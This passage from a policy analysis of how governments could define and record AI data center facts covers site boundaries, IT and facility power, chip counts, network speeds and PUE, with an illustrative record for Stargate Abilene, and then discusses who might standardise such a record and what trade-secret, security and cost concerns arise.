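The USCC glossary can guide readers, but it is not a basis for counting data centers. It describes them as "large facilities" with thousands of specialised chips, servers and networking systems, and does not mention power supply or cooling. A room with one rack would not qualify, although the US government has counted such rooms as data centers. USCC has improved the glossary by adding entries for "compute" and "interconnect", which the June version lacked. But the entry for "interconnect" covers only electrical connections within a chip or between chips. Long links between racks and buildings usually use optical fibre, so the glossary still has no term for the network that turns separate machines into a cluster.

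The OECD's main difficulty is deciding which country computing power belongs to. A US company's data center in Ireland could count as Irish by location or American by ownership. If customers in France rent it over the internet, France has access to it too. The OECD leaves policymakers to decide whether foreign-owned or foreign-located computing can be "domestic".

The OECD also had trouble separating AI from other computing. One large cloud provider estimated that its business customers spent 7 to 10 percent of their computing budgets on AI, and that about 40 percent of that AI spending went to CPU-based systems. A count of AI chips would have missed those systems. The estimate is from 2022 or earlier, so the shares are probably very different now, but AI is still hard to separate from other computing.

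A later OECD working paper by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, avoids both problems by measuring something narrower. It counts the regions where major cloud providers offer hardware suitable for AI and sorts them by location. A region can contain several data centers, and the count doesn't give the number of chips. It also omits private clusters, so xAI's Colossus 1 would not have appeared in it while xAI used the machines only for its own models.

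The fields in Epoch AI's directory come closest to a usable record of a site. The directory lists IT power and performance for all 96 sites, the hardware owner for 86 and the user for 71. The power and performance figures cover every site because Epoch AI estimates what companies don't disclose. Epoch AI marks each owner and user as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and each chip count as a company disclosure or an estimate. An official record would benefit from similar labels.

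### One definition for everyone or one for each law

The argument for a single definition of each term is that officials could add up and compare figures from different schemes, and companies could prepare one set of data instead of several. Omaar and Pasricha apply similar reasoning to energy. They want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US Department of Energy to develop a common way of measuring the energy AI systems use per unit of work. They also want the United States to promote it through the G7 and the OECD, so that countries don't measure this energy use inconsistently.

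The rival argument is that a definition has to suit the purpose of the law that contains it. NERC defines a "large load" as one or more industrial or commercial facilities at a single site that could threaten the grid's reliability. ps-wiki's *Large Load* (2025), which reproduces the definition, lists arc furnaces and hydrogen plants among the examples. This definition is sensible for a grid rule but useless for an AI rule. An AI rule may also need a minimum network speed, which makes no difference to the grid.

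Amending a shared definition can also change the scope of every law that relies on it. If ten laws had relied on the White House budget office's definition of a federal data center, the office's 2019 amendment would have affected all ten.

The rival argument is convincing about scope, since one law may have good reasons to start at 1 MW and another at 100 MW. But it doesn't extend to measurement, because no law benefits from uncertainty about whether those megawatts include cooling.

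This suggests a middle course, in which governments agree on a short list of facts about each site and how to state them, and each law sets its own thresholds. The ISO/IEC standards on data center performance already work this way. They define measures such as PUE, but the series "does not specify limits or targets" for any of them, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC (2026), the current PUE standard. A government can therefore set a maximum PUE without changing how PUE is calculated.

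### An illustrative record for Stargate Abilene

The record below is an illustration, and no organisation has adopted it. Its entries combine Epoch AI's data with statements by the companies involved.

| Field | What to state | Stargate Abilene | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | Buildings included, address | Campus of eight buildings in Abilene, Texas | Public records |
| Building operator | Company | Crusoe | Company statements |
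| Hardware owner | Company | Oracle | Epoch AI, "confident" |
| User | Main users of the computing | OpenAI | Epoch AI, "confident" |
| IT power | MW, installed or available | 824 MW | Epoch AI |
| Facility power | MW at peak | About 1,180 MW | Estimate |
| Chip type and count | Exact model, packages or dies | Roughly 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, counted as packages | Estimate |
| Performance | Operations per second, number format, sparsity | About 2 × 10²¹, 8-bit, without sparsity | Calculated from the chips |
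| Network speed within the site | Gbit/s per chip and between buildings | Empty | None |
| Network speed to other sites | Gbit/s to each site | Empty | None |
| Status and date | Buildings in use, date of each figure | Six of eight delivered by September 2026. The latest IT power figure covers all eight | Oracle, Epoch AI |

The two network fields are empty, and Epoch AI's directory has no columns for them. Without that data, the record can't show whether Abilene is one compute cluster or eight, or whether it could be used with another site to train a model.

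Some of the completed fields are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's chip records for Abilene include 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips in May 2026, but both the type and the number are estimates. Epoch AI inferred the type partly from cooling units that are slightly larger than those on the earlier buildings. It usually calculates chip numbers and performance from IT power, so all three entries may depend on a single estimate.

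Every figure also needs its own date. In March 2026, Epoch AI put Abilene's facility power at 288 MW. Dividing that by the latest IT power of 824 MW would give a PUE of 0.35, which is impossible, since a data center can't use less power than the computers inside it.

Figures for IT power also need a label, because the EU threshold is based on installed hardware and the UK bill uses available power. The record would have to include both figures, or at least specify which one it gives.

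The site boundary is the hardest field to standardise, because one law may count a whole campus as one site while another counts each building. The simplest solution is to record each building separately and give all buildings on a campus the same site number. A regulator could then count the eight buildings at Abilene together or separately without asking for new data. Equipment that serves the whole campus, such as a substation, would be listed once under the site number to avoid counting it eight times.

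An official could use these facts to apply most of the thresholds in existing and former rules, but a common record can't serve every law. NERC's proposed standards also depend on the voltage of the grid connection, so applying them would require an extra field. A rule for data centers used "primarily" for AI would require information about the work the machines do, which changes too often to record this way.

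### How PUE became a standard

PUE shows how an industry measure can become an international standard. The Green Grid introduced it in 2007. At first, operators calculated it from snapshots of power use. Mission Critical's *Data Center PUE vs. ASHRAE 90.4* calls this a loophole. An operator could, for instance, take the reading on a cold day, when cooling needed little power. A 2011 revision based PUE on energy use over a whole year.

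PUE became an ISO/IEC standard in 2016, nine years after its introduction. The second edition, published in January 2026, added a version of PUE for buildings that contain both a data center and something else, such as offices. It also added a requirement for cases where an operator can't measure energy use in the specified way. EU law now requires operators to report PUE, which began as a voluntary industry measure.

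Data Center Dynamics' *Is PUE too long in the tooth?* cites Uptime Institute figures showing that the industry's average PUE fell from around 2.5 in 2007 to around 1.5. This suggests that a definition can stay useful even when what it measures changes a lot. The typical data center of 2007 would be inefficient today, but its PUE is still meaningful. The figures are weaker evidence that PUE caused the improvement, because operators had a financial reason to save energy anyway.

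PUE is a single ratio, and a low PUE is good publicity. A record of AI compute would have neither advantage. A standard way to state computing performance would often make companies look worse. Oracle, for example, could not have called its 2024 cluster "zettascale" if the standard required 8-bit speeds without sparsity. Companies may therefore be less willing to develop a standard for performance than they were for energy.

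Nine years would also be too long to wait. If the performance of the largest AI data center keeps doubling every seven months, it will double about 15 times in that period. But people used PUE long before it was an ISO/IEC standard and corrected its faults along the way, so a common record could also start as a rough version.

### Who could agree on a common record

ISO and IEC have the most relevant experience, since their joint subcommittee on sustainability, IT and data centres prepared the PUE standard. China takes part in ISO and IEC but is not a member of the OECD, which matters for a vocabulary meant to cover the world's largest clusters. However, the ISO and IEC process is slow, the standards are voluntary, and readers usually have to buy them. Journalists and local officials are unlikely to change how they use a term if they can't read its definition for free.

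The OECD can bring governments together and publishes its work openly. Its expert group on AI compute included industry from the start, and its co-chairs came from Nvidia, Anthropic and the UK government. But the group focused on national capacity, and the later working paper counts cloud regions, so the OECD would have to start measuring individual sites or persuade its members to do so.

Statistical agencies can require companies to answer their questions, which neither of these organisations can do. The US Energy Information Administration already plans a mandatory survey of data centers and will have to define the terms it uses. However, its authority ends at the US border, and because it covers energy, it may have no reason to ask about chips or networks.

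Industry groups know best what operators can measure, as The Green Grid showed. They should help write the definitions, but DigitalEurope's part in the EU confidentiality clause is a good reason not to let them decide what the public can see.

The most realistic plan is probably to begin with a statistical agency, which could test the fields for site boundary, IT power and facility power in a survey it has to write anyway. The OECD could then help other countries adopt the same fields, and ISO and IEC could turn the measurement methods into a standard once operators had found the problems with them. The fields for chips and networks would need a different sponsor, most likely an agency responsible for AI or export controls.

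### Trade secrets, site security and cost

Agreeing on what a field means doesn't require anyone to publish the data in it. Companies will object that a detailed record reveals trade secrets, so governments could decide field by field who sees the data. They could publish power and water use, which affect the neighbours and the grid, and keep chip counts, customers and network speeds confidential.

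The EU clause makes no such distinction. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that it could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Members of the European Parliament have since called the clause "unlawful" and asked the Commission to scrap it, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

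Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that the data on each site are kept secret because operators might otherwise stop reporting, despite their legal duty. This is possible, but reporting has been poor even with confidentiality. Most eligible data centres didn't report in the first round, and the Commission considers only 80 percent of the data it received accurate and reliable. The Commission also plans to publish sustainability scores for individual data centres, so it already accepts that some site-level information can be public.

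Site security is a better reason to limit the record. The address of a large data center is rarely secret, and Epoch AI found most of the data centers in its directory through public records. Details of backup power, cable routes and building layout could help an attacker, but the illustrative record contains none of these, though it does include link speeds. A central database of every site would still attract hackers, so the agency that holds it would need to protect it well.

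The work involved depends on the field and the operator. In the OECD group's survey, 27 percent of respondents said they measured their AI compute capacity, and another 22 percent used some metrics, but not regularly. A further 31 percent didn't measure it at all, and the rest didn't know. Many organisations would therefore have to do new work to answer a question about operations per second. It would be easier for the owners of the largest sites, who have invoices for every chip and a meter at the grid connection.

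The PUE standard accommodates operators with less equipment by offering measurement categories from basic to advanced and having operators state which one they used. A record for AI compute could likewise accept estimates from small operators and require measurements from large ones, as long as each figure is labeled as estimated or measured. The chip model and count would be enough for the performance field, because an official could look up the chip's speed on its data sheet and multiply it by the count.
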